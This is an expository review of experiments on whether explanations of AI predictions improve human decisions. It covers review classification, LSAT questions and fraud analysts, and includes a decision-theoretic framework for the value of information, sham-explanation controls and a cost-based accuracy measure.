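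The statement about accuracy helped at least as much as either explanation, but workers did not use the figure to judge how reliable the AI was. In an additional test, some workers read that the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. They still followed the AI more and scored higher than workers who read nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the message added that the AI was correct 5 out of 10 times.

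Lai and Tan also tested heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Workers followed the AI's answer 73.4% of the time with a random heatmap and 78.7% with a real one, both significantly more often than when they saw only the AI's answer. Lai and Tan conclude that the real weights gave people useful information, beyond a placebo effect. However, a worker who always copied the AI would have scored about 87%, higher than any group's score. Anything that made workers follow the AI more often was therefore likely to improve their scores here, whether or not it was informative.

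### Beer, books and logic questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that results like these give little reason to involve people, since the AI would do better alone. They studied *complementary performance*, in which a person with an AI does better than either would separately. To make this possible, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person.

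They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two of them, workers judged whether a review was positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and Amazon book reviews in the other. In the third, workers answered multiple-choice logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
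| People alone, in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |

About 100 people completed each condition. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, so the comparison group had more to go on than Lai and Tan's workers, who saw only the AI's answer. The explanations came in three forms:

- *One-sided* explanations highlighted the words that most favoured the AI's answer.
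- *Two-sided* explanations also highlighted the words that favoured the next most likely answer.
- *Adaptive* explanations were one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was not.

For the reviews, LIME selected the words. In a further adaptive condition, a researcher chose the phrases by hand to see whether better explanations would help more. No software could write good explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher adapted explanations from a preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style.

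On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% in the main experiment, people with the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and people who also had one-sided explanations scored 88%. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not contribute to the improvement. The other two tasks gave the same result, and the hand-picked phrases did no better than LIME's. The experiment was large enough to detect a useful effect. The reported spread of scores implies a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so one-sided explanations are unlikely to have improved accuracy on the beer reviews by more than a point.

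#### Right and wrong recommendations

Bansal and colleagues analysed right and wrong recommendations separately and, as with the food plates, found a difference that wasn't visible in the overall scores. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, one-sided explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so people were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

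The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about 8. A one-point gain on the 42 therefore offsets a five-point loss on the 8 and leaves the overall score almost unchanged.

The book reviews were an exception, as one-sided explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have discovered early that the AI made obvious errors and trusted it less from then on. Most people who worked alone judged these reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were easy to see, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in this task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the LSAT.

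#### What confidence already told people

The confidence scores may explain why explanations had so little room to help. The AI was right about 24 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was most confident, but only 18 of the other 25. Suppose someone accepted every confident recommendation and judged the other reviews unaided, with the 82% accuracy that people averaged when working alone. They would get 24 + 0.82 × 25 = 44.5 reviews right, or 89%, which is what the group with confidence scores achieved. The calculation is only illustrative, because people probably find those other 25 reviews harder than average. But it shows that a simple rule based on confidence could produce the improvement without any explanation.

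Participants nevertheless liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw hand-picked adaptive explanations said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Few seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, as the researchers had hoped. Of 409 comments that the researchers analysed, 17 described doing this, while 29 described using the highlights to read faster. Faster reading could be a benefit, but the experiment did not measure speed.

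### The value of information

Hotel reviews and beer reviews thus gave different answers about explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that nobody can interpret such differences without first working out how much there was to gain. They do this with statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. A decision problem has four parts:

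- The *state* is the fact that matters and that the decision-maker does not know, such as whether a patient has a disease.
- The *action* is what the decision-maker chooses, such as whether to order a biopsy.
- The *utility* is a number for how good each action is in each state.
- The *signal* is everything the decision-maker sees before choosing, which may include the patient's record, a model's prediction and an explanation.

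The framework compares people with an imaginary reasoner who knows how often every combination of signal and state occurs and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The reasoner's average score with the signal is the *rational benchmark*. Without the signal, the reasoner must choose the same action for everyone, and the best score possible in this way is the *rational baseline*. In symbols, with *a* for the action, *s* for the state and *v* for the signal,

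baseline = max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

benchmark = E<sub>*v*</sub>[ max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*] ],

where E stands for an average. The only difference is that the benchmark allows a new choice of action for each signal. The benchmark minus the baseline is the value of the signal.

#### A biopsy

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone is worth 0.5 either way. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else about them has two options:

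- biopsy everyone: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30
- biopsy nobody: 0.50

The baseline is therefore 0.50. Now suppose that the patient's record separates patients into two groups. In 30% of cases, the record implies a probability of disease of 0.8. In the other 70%, it implies a probability of about 0.09, which keeps the overall rate at 30%. A biopsy is worth ordering when the probability is above 0.5, so the ideal reasoner orders one for the first group only:

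0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.24 + 0.35 = 0.59.

The record is worth 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09. A perfect test for the disease would give 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so even that would be worth only 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15.

Information has value in this framework only if it can change the decision. Suppose a different record put half of the patients at a risk of 0.45 and half at 0.15. The doctor would learn a good deal about who is at risk, but she would still biopsy nobody because neither group reaches 0.5. The record would have no value for this decision, and no explanation could help her use it to decide better.

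### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Most explanations in this field, such as LIME's highlighted words, are calculated from the input and the model's prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation has no value for the ideal reasoner, who has already seen both.

Write *x* for the input, *ŷ* for the prediction and *z* for the explanation. Since *x* and *ŷ* fully determine *z*, adding *z* does not change the probability of any state:

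p(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = p(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*).

If the probabilities stay the same, the best action and the score do too. Economists call a signal derived from another a *garbling* of the original. It may keep all the original information or lose some, but it cannot add any. The same argument applies to the AI's prediction, which is also calculated from the input, so an ideal reader of hotel reviews would not need the AI at all.

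The proof depends on the person seeing all of the model's inputs. If a model uses a blood test result that is missing from the doctor's screen, an explanation that mentions it gives her new information, which could help even an ideal reasoner. The proof also doesn't cover the LSAT explanations, because one of their sources was a preparation book that contained the right answers.

Any benefit from an ordinary explanation must therefore come from offsetting a human limitation. Guo and colleagues describe two. Some people miss some of the information in the input. A radiologist may overlook a faint shadow on an X-ray, and a heatmap may draw her eye to it. Others have the right information but do not act on it consistently, perhaps because they are short of time. If an explanation helps them judge whether a prediction is likely to be right, they can decide more quickly when to accept it.

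Someone who proposes a new explanation method therefore needs to say what people are likely to miss or misjudge, and how the explanation would correct it. Showing that the explanation describes the model accurately is not enough.

### Three values of an explanation

The explanation has no value to the ideal reasoner, so the framework measures the value of the information that the explanation might help people use. Guo and colleagues define three quantities.

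*The theoretical value* is the benchmark with the full input minus the baseline. In the biopsy example, this difference is 0.09. It is the most that case-by-case information can improve on the best fixed choice. If it is small, the task is a poor one for testing explanations.

*The human-complementary value* is how much better an ideal reasoner who sees both the human's judgement and the input would score than one who sees only the judgement. Suppose doctors, working alone, pick out 30% of patients as likely to be ill, and 70% of those patients are ill. A reasoner who acted on the doctors' judgements alone would score 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56. If a reasoner who also saw the patients' records could score 0.60, the complementary value would be 0.04, less than half of the theoretical value.

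*The behavioural value* is the explanation's effect on real people, measured in an experiment. It is the average score of people who see the explanation, minus the average score in the model-only condition. If doctors scored 0.54 without the explanation and 0.55 with it, the behavioural value would be 0.01.

Without the explanation, these doctors were 0.06 short of the best possible score, so an increase of 0.01 closed a sixth of the gap, which is less disappointing than the increase looks by itself. Unlike the other two values, the behavioural value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than the baseline, for instance by ordering far too many biopsies.

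In the first version of their paper, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) illustrate the difference between the theoretical and complementary values with house prices. An ideal reasoner who knew a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material would have an average percentage error 24.2 points lower than one who knew only the general distribution of prices. If the reasoner already had a person's estimate of the price, the same facts would reduce the error by only 9 points, because the estimate already reflected most of the useful information in them.

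Researchers can calculate the theoretical value from past cases alone, and the complementary value from past cases and people's unaided judgements. They can therefore calculate both before they build an interface or recruit anyone to test an explanation. If either value is low, they can look for a better task instead of running the experiment.

### The two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the data from both review experiments, with a utility of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the behavioural values.

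| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap | +0.10 |
| Hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +0.08 |
| Hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +0.07 |
| Sentiment of reviews | All types | −0.02 to +0.01 |

Explanations had more room to help on the hotel reviews than on the beer reviews. Half of the hotel reviews were fake, so someone who gave the same answer every time would score 0.50. The AI scored 0.87 from the text alone, so an ideal reader could gain at least 0.37 from the text. Workers who saw only the AI's answer scored 0.62, which left at least 0.25 to gain. The heatmap delivered about two-fifths of that 0.25. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's confidence already scored 0.89, so a perfect explanation could have added no more than 0.11. By the researchers' own estimates, explanations had little to add there.

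#### Which comparison group

The size of the gain in the hotel task depends on the comparison group. Guo and colleagues compared workers who had explanations with those who saw only the AI's answer. Lai and Tan's figures confirm this, since the gain over the answer alone is 10.6 points for the heatmap (72.5 − 61.9) and 7.8 points for the examples (69.7 − 61.9). If the comparison had been with workers who had no AI, the heatmap would have appeared to add 21 points.

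Even so, a bare prediction is a weak baseline, because a developer can easily tell users how accurate the model is. Workers who read that the AI was 87% accurate scored two points higher than those who saw the heatmap. No group saw both, so it is unclear whether heatmaps would help people who already know how accurate the AI is. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people in every AI condition saw the AI's confidence, and explanations added nothing. The two sets of results may therefore differ less than they seem to, since explanations may help only people who have no other indication of how far to trust an AI.

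#### What the random heatmaps imply

A random heatmap contains no information about the review or the model, but it produced about two-thirds of the real heatmap's gain. A positive behavioural value therefore does not show that people learned anything from an explanation's content.

It is possible to go further and work out how people with each kind of heatmap treated right and wrong answers. Let *r* be the share of the AI's right answers that people followed and *w* the share of its wrong answers. With an AI that is right 87% of the time,

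answers followed = 0.87*r* + 0.13*w*

correct answers = 0.87*r* + 0.13(1 − *w*).

People with real heatmaps followed 78.7% of the AI's answers and were correct 72.5% of the time, which gives *r* ≈ 0.79 and *w* ≈ 0.74. People with random heatmaps followed 73.4% and were correct about 69% of the time, which gives *r* ≈ 0.74 and *w* ≈ 0.67. The real heatmaps led people to accept more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones, and the gap between *r* and *w* was no larger than with random heatmaps.

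These figures are approximate, but they agree with Lai and Tan's significance tests. People followed the AI's right answers significantly more often than its wrong ones when they saw a random heatmap, but not when they saw a real one. This casts doubt on the conclusion that people found useful information in the weights. The real heatmaps persuaded people to follow the AI more often, which was enough to raise scores because the AI was so much better than the workers. In the beer experiment, where the AI and the people were evenly matched, persuasion could raise scores much less.

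Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They separate the losses people incur by following an AI too often or too rarely from those they incur by failing to tell one case from another.

#### A model audit without human judges

The paper also applies the framework to auditing a language model. The researchers trained one model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. A judge saw a prompt and one model's continuation, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on the toxic or the harmless comments. The explanation listed up to five features detected by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding patterns in a network's internal activity.

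A language model, Qwen3-14B, took the place of human judges. It made the decisions with and without the explanation, and it also wrote the descriptions of the features. Only the instructions that came with features told the model to act as a security analyst, so the two conditions differed in more than the explanation. The demonstration shows how to set up an audit as a decision problem, but it does not measure whether such explanations help human auditors. A later section considers when simulated participants can replace people.

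### Do explanations help only when people can check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked on the experiments with beer reviews, books and the LSAT, offer a simpler account of why explanations so often fail. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that knowing how the model reached the answer is largely irrelevant.

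Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path could take a long time, but a person can follow the drawn path in seconds and see whether it leads through. If it runs into a wall, the person can reject the explanation and search the maze alone, though a faulty path does not prove that there is no other way through.

The same kind of explanation can allow verification in one task but not in another. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it, the reader can verify the answer. If it labels a film review positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still does not know whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible. When the AI predicts a future event, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation can let a judge verify the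 prediction at the time of the decision.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 experimental tasks. In five of them, people with explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone, and the researchers could attribute the improvement to the explanations. Fok and Weld classified only these five as tasks where the explanations let people verify the AI's answer.

That pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and some of their choices are debatable. They record the food-plate explanations as feature importance that did not allow verification, but one of the two types showed similar plates, and a participant could see that churros did not belong with plates of sweet potato fries. They also count a trivia experiment as a success, although Bansal and colleagues had listed it as one where the AI would have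 done better alone.

Fok and Weld's standard for success is also stricter than the behavioural value. They count the hotel-review experiment as a failure because no group of workers matched the AI, even though heatmaps raised accuracy by about ten points. Guo and colleagues would count any improvement over the model-only condition as a success. Fok and Weld's standard is more relevant for a website that could let the AI decide. Where the law requires a human decision, an explanation that brings people closer to the AI's accuracy may still be useful.

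#### Where the two accounts disagree

Mazes do not distinguish between the two accounts. The path can be computed from the maze, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from being shown it. People gain a lot because finding the path themselves takes time and effort. Helping people verify an answer is therefore one way an explanation can make up for human limits. Guo and colleagues accept that people with no relevant knowledge need an explanation that directly indicates whether the answer is likely to be right.

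They disagree about people who do know something about the task. Guo and colleagues argue that such people can compare the model's reasons with their own understanding. A doctor who sees that a model diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, even though she has not verified whether the patient has cancer. One participant in the beer and book experiments described this kind of check, writing that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times".

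Fok and Weld mention the lung example themselves, but expect such cases to be rare. A model often makes a mistake for a reason that looks sensible, so the explanation doesn't reveal the mistake. It may also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who rejects the reason then rejects a correct answer. Someone who avoids both accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones still has to solve the problem without help.

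The review experiments favour Fok and Weld on this point, though not decisively. Real heatmaps were no better than random highlighting at helping workers tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and one-sided explanations made people worse at catching mistakes in two of the three tasks that Bansal and colleagues tested. But the workers in the hotel task performed at chance on their own, so they had almost no knowledge to compare with the model's reasons, and Guo and colleagues would not expect heatmaps to help them. One-sided explanations helped when the AI was wrong only in the book review task, where people could easily recognise its errors. A fairer test would vary how much participants know while keeping the task and the explanation the same.

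### Limits of the ideal benchmark

The theoretical value can help researchers choose a task, but not an explanation. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability* that the upper limit is a property of the task. It is the same for a careful heatmap and a random one because both leave the ideal reasoner with the same information. Only an experiment with people can show which explanation helps more.

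The limit is also hard to estimate for text and images. No two reviews are identical, so an ideal reasoner with access to the dataset could memorise which ones are fake and score 100%. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar reviews into clusters and treat each cluster as a single signal. They choose the clusters that give the highest score while performing almost equally well on two halves of the data.

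This solution creates another problem, noted in the paper's appendix. The estimated limit applies to people only if they see the simplified signals instead of the full reviews, but the workers in both experiments read the full reviews. A cluster might combine two beer reviews that use similar words but reach opposite verdicts, and a careful reader could tell them apart. People could therefore exceed the estimated limit, and a low estimate for the sentiment task may partly reflect the clustering. The simpler figure of 0.11 for the beer reviews avoids this problem because nobody can score more than 100%.

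The results also depend on the utilities. In the biopsy example, leaving the patient alone was worth 0.5. If it were worth 0.3, the same record would be worth 0.15 instead of 0.09. If it were worth 0.85, the record would be worth nothing, because a probability of 0.8 would no longer justify a biopsy. When the utilities are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the lowest value over a range of possible payoffs. This is cautious, but a wide enough range will make almost any imperfect signal look worthless.

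Participants also need to know the scoring rule. Hullman argues that researchers often leave people to guess what counts as good performance, or score them by a different rule from the one they were given. The beer experiment has a mild form of this problem, because the reanalysis counted only accuracy while participants were also offered bonuses. They earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they exceeded 90% and a larger one above 95%. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 84% and missed the bonus, so participants could have benefited from taking risks that did not improve their expected accuracy.

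Some benefits of explanations may not fit into a utility function. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman presents the framework to a general audience, and several readers object that it leaves out responsibility and respect. One argues that a radiologist who is liable for mistakes may reasonably refuse to use a program that gives no reasons, even if it is more accurate than most specialists. An explanation could then lead more people to use the program without improving any of their decisions. Another suggests that a loan officer might approve an applicant because the explanation showed that the model had unjustly penalised him. That decision might be worse by the bank's measure of repayment. Hullman agrees that a complete theory should cover cases in which the formal decision problem is wrong, and the paper leaves them to future work.

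## Fraud review: two studies of the same analysts

The workers in the review experiments had no special knowledge of reviews, and a wrong answer cost them a few cents at most. Two further studies tested explanations on three professional analysts who check a large online retailer's orders for card fraud. The second study used the same analysts but a different design, and came to different conclusions.

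The retailer's model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software automatically approves orders below 500, about 82% of orders, and declines those above 617, about 3%. The analysts handle the orders in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules have flagged. They see the addresses, the items, the type of device, the location of the internet connection and the history of the card or account. Both studies used past orders, so the researchers knew which ones were fraudulent. The studies are application-grounded evaluations in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, because the intended users did a close copy of their real work.

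### Data, score, explanation

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave fraud analysts information in three stages. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. The analysts first judged 200 orders from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score added, and finally 300 with each of three kinds of explanation added as well. They could only accept or decline an order. The researchers aimed for a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent.

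Every explanation listed the six features with the most influence on the score, with those pointing towards fraud in red and those pointing away from it in green. Only the method of calculating that influence differed. Besides LIME, the researchers used SHAP and TreeInterpreter. SHAP applies a rule from game theory, averaging what a feature contributes over all the combinations of other features it could join. TreeInterpreter follows an order's path down each decision tree and credits every change in the prediction to the feature that caused it.

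| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy from 62 to 51%. Explanations recovered between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy, and the analysts remained faster than with data alone. Jesus and colleagues counted a result as significant at p < 0.10. The drop in accuracy met that threshold (p = 0.08), but the recovery did not. They had chosen 300 orders per method to detect differences of 15 points, so gains of 5 to 9 points could easily go undetected.

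The drop in accuracy is partly due to the different mix of orders in the two conditions. The reported percentages fit 92 frauds among 200 orders in the data-only condition and 104 among 196 in the score condition. The analysts declined only about a quarter of the orders in either condition, so they made more mistakes when more of the orders were fraudulent. If exactly half the orders in each condition had been fraudulent, the same rates of catching fraud and declining genuine orders would have given accuracies of 60.1% and 52.7%. A drop of 7 points instead of 11 would probably not have been statistically significant.

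After each explanation, the analysts also rated whether it had helped them. They rated LIME worst for speed, and they were slowest when using it. Ratings can evidently be informative when the question is this specific. The researchers suspect that the analysts found LIME repetitive. It used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. The methods also gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than two of their six features.

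### Changing the experiment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, thought that the first study had departed too far from the analysts' daily work. Four of the nine researchers had taken part in it. They used the same retailer, model and explanation methods, with orders the analysts had not seen before, and made these main changes:

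- Fraud made up 15% of the orders, the actual rate among those the analysts review.
- Analysts could escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- Each condition had 500 orders.
- Two new conditions showed sham explanations, which contained nothing useful about the score.
- The main measure of correct decisions was their cost to the retailer.
- After every order, in every condition, the analysts rated their confidence and the information they had received.

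### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy treats a $20 order like a $2,000 one, and a missed fraud like a lost sale. The new measure, *Percent Dollar Regret* (PDR), is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = 1 − realised revenue / possible revenue.

Revenue here includes what a customer is likely to spend in future. The researchers chose the weights from the data and from conversations with the analysts:

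- Approving a genuine order is worth $4 for every dollar of its value, one for the sale and three for later purchases.
- Declining a genuine order does not lose all of this, because the customer may pay another way and may come back. With a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, the loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 per dollar.
- Approving a fraudulent order costs 3 per dollar. The retailer refunds the cardholder, loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.
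- Declining a fraudulent order neither gains nor loses anything.

The formula is therefore

PDR = (0.8 × value of genuine orders declined + 3 × value of fraud approved) / (4 × value of all genuine orders).

Take ten orders of $100 each, two of them fraudulent. The eight genuine orders have a possible value of 4 × $800 = $3,200. One analyst catches both frauds but also declines two genuine orders, and another approves all ten:

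- two genuine orders declined: 0.8 × $200 / $3,200 = 5%
- two frauds approved: 3 × $200 / $3,200 = 18.75%

Both analysts are right about eight orders out of ten, an accuracy of 80%, but the second costs the retailer almost four times as much. The cost also depends on the size of the order. Declining a single genuine order of $1,000 costs $800, more than the $600 lost on the two frauds.

The weights also change which decision is best for a doubtful order. To be right as often as possible, an analyst should decline an order if it is more likely than not to be fraudulent. To minimise PDR, she should decline it when the expected cost of approving it is higher than the expected cost of declining it. If *p* is the probability of fraud, that means

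3*p* > 0.8(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.21.

An analyst who declines an order with a 30% risk of fraud will usually be wrong, and the retailer will still be better off.

The published paper has a sign error that could confuse anyone repeating the calculation. It gives the weight for approved fraud as −3, but its formula adds this term to the losses. With −3, the two missed frauds in the example would produce a regret of −18.75%, as if the retailer had profited from them. At the error rates in the paper's results, and with orders of equal size, all seven conditions would have a negative PDR. The paper reports positive values throughout, which only +3 can produce, so the error seems to affect the notation and not the results. The minus sign would make sense for revenue, which an approved fraud reduces, but regret counts that loss as a positive amount.

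### Faster with the score, slower with explanations

| Shown to the analysts | PDR | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine orders declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
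| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

This time the score improved accuracy by nearly 6 points (p = 0.03) and saved 28 seconds per order. It did not appreciably lower PDR, because the analysts caught no more fraud than before. They only declined fewer genuine orders, a mistake that costs less than approving fraudulent ones.

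Adding explanations to the score made no significant difference to PDR, accuracy or the share of orders escalated. SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 (p = 0.03). The 6 extra seconds with LIME were not significant.

LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest PDR. With LIME, the analysts declined fewer genuine orders and missed more fraud than with the score alone. This raised accuracy because genuine orders are much more common, but the missed fraud cost the retailer more than the extra approved orders earned. Neither difference was significant, so LIME may not have had this effect, but the figures show how easily the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Approving every order without looking would also be more accurate than the analysts were in any condition, since it would be right 85% of the time. If all orders were the same size, its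 PDR would be about 13%, worse than the analysts' in any condition.

The decision times also depend on an assumption. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior analyst always reaches the right answer, and added ten minutes for each escalated order. The score reduced escalations from 5.9 to 2.2% of orders, which accounts for 0.037 × 600 = 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. The three analysts themselves worked only about 6 seconds faster. After the same correction, SHAP and TreeInterpreter each add a delay of 10 or 11 seconds, roughly what one might expect from six more lines to read.

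The analysts said they were sure of their decision for 12% of orders with data alone, 24% with the score, and over 10 percentage points more than that with explanations (p < 0.001). As in the food-plate experiment, a survey would have made the explanations look better than the decisions did. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted features had matched past decisions, and suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant data would be easier to find.

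### Sham explanations as a control

One sham condition highlighted features picked at random. The other highlighted details that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address.

A sham explanation works like a placebo in a drug trial. Comparing it with no explanation shows the effect of having something extra on the screen, and comparing it with a real explanation shows the effect of the content. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found 11 studies of technology users that made the first comparison and only four that made the second. The fraud experiment allows both comparisons.

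By PDR, the analysts did about as well with the shams as with the real explanations, and they spent at least as long on each order. Excluding the ten minutes added for each escalation, they took about 49 seconds per order with random features and 53 with irrelevant details, compared with 42 to 49 seconds with the real methods. They were slower with SHAP than with random features only when the added time was included, because they escalated more orders with SHAP. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead suggested that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end of the experiment.

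The analysts could tell real explanations from sham ones, but did not make better decisions with the real ones. They were less confident with the shams, and rated the information lower than when they had seen only the data, although the same data was still on the screen. In the hotel-review experiment, random highlighting had improved people's scores by making them follow an AI that was far better than they were. The fraud analysts reviewed only the orders on which the model was unsure, so following it more closely would have helped them less.

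The sham explanations look worse when only fraudulent orders are counted. Analysts caught 30% of the fraud when shown irrelevant details, compared with 49% when shown the score alone. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders, but chance would still produce a gap this large only one or two times in a hundred. The gap hardly affects PDR, presumably because the missed frauds were small compared with the genuine orders in that condition. With many pairs of conditions to compare, one could show a gap like this by accident, but the result is still a reason not to describe the shams as harmless.

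Very few studies in the field use sham explanations as a control, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) found that most studies compared explanations with no explanation. It cited a proposal to use uninformative explanations instead, since people tend to comply with a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. Rong and colleagues recommend using both kinds of control when a study compares several methods. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that a comparison with no explanation is flawed, because almost any explanation that is not obviously false will make users more satisfied.

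*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found a similar result with a sham that was much harder to recognise. It tested prose explanations written by a language model for the task of judging how large a prediction's error was. The sham was an explanation of the same kind from a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% without any text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong one, and the differences were not significant. Average confidence rose significantly from 3.81 without any text to 3.95 with the right one. With the wrong text it rose to 3.90, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.051).

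### What the two studies disagree about

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the first study. That is fair for the score, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in the later experiment. The contrast is weaker for explanations, because neither study found that they made the analysts significantly more accurate than the score did. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but the 2021 paper reports that the improvement over the score alone was not significant. Its abstract says only that all the explanation methods improved accuracy.

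Changing the share of fraud or the measure of success can alter a ranking even if the analysts behave the same way. The next table applies both changes to the first study. It keeps the rates at which the analysts caught fraud and declined genuine orders, sets the share of fraud to 15%, and assumes that all orders are the same size.

| First study, recalculated | Accuracy as reported | Accuracy with 15% fraud | PDR with 15% fraud |
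|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

When fraud falls to 15% of orders, data alone drops from first place to fourth. The analysts caught the most fraud with data alone, but they approved more genuine orders when they had explanations, and 85% of orders are now genuine. The cost measure brings data alone back almost level with the best because it puts more weight on catching fraud. The main finding of 2021, that analysts decide best without the model, therefore depended on a share of fraud they would never see at work. Researchers still use balanced samples. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), for example, tested an AI agent on 60 cases, half of them fraudulent. The agent reviewed a classifier's output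 and wrote a rationale for its own verdict. It judged 39 cases correctly, while the classifier's score alone would have got 43 right.

But neither change removes the advantage of explanations over the score in the first study. With the recalculated figures, the analysts were still 6 to 8 points more accurate with explanations, and PDR was 1.4 to 2.3 points lower. The advantage disappeared in the second study mainly because the analysts did much better with the score alone. They caught 49% of the fraud, up from 25%, and declined 12% of genuine orders, down from 20%. In the other conditions that both studies tested, the share of fraud caught rose by only 7 to 15 points.

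Several things could have caused this:

- *The meaning of the score.* Making half of the sample fraudulent multiplied the odds of fraud at every score by almost six. An order that would normally have carried a 15% risk now carried a 50% risk. The analysts knew the system well, and if they read the scores in the usual way, the scores would have falsely reassured them. This fits the low share of fraud they caught in 2021, but it does not explain why they also declined more genuine orders.
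- *Escalation.* Analysts in the second study could pass on the orders they found hardest. With the score alone they did so for only 11 orders out of 500. Even if all of these had been frauds, and the researchers had counted them as caught, they would explain no more than 15 of the 24 points.
- *Experience.* The analysts had already been through one experiment with the same model and the same types of explanation.
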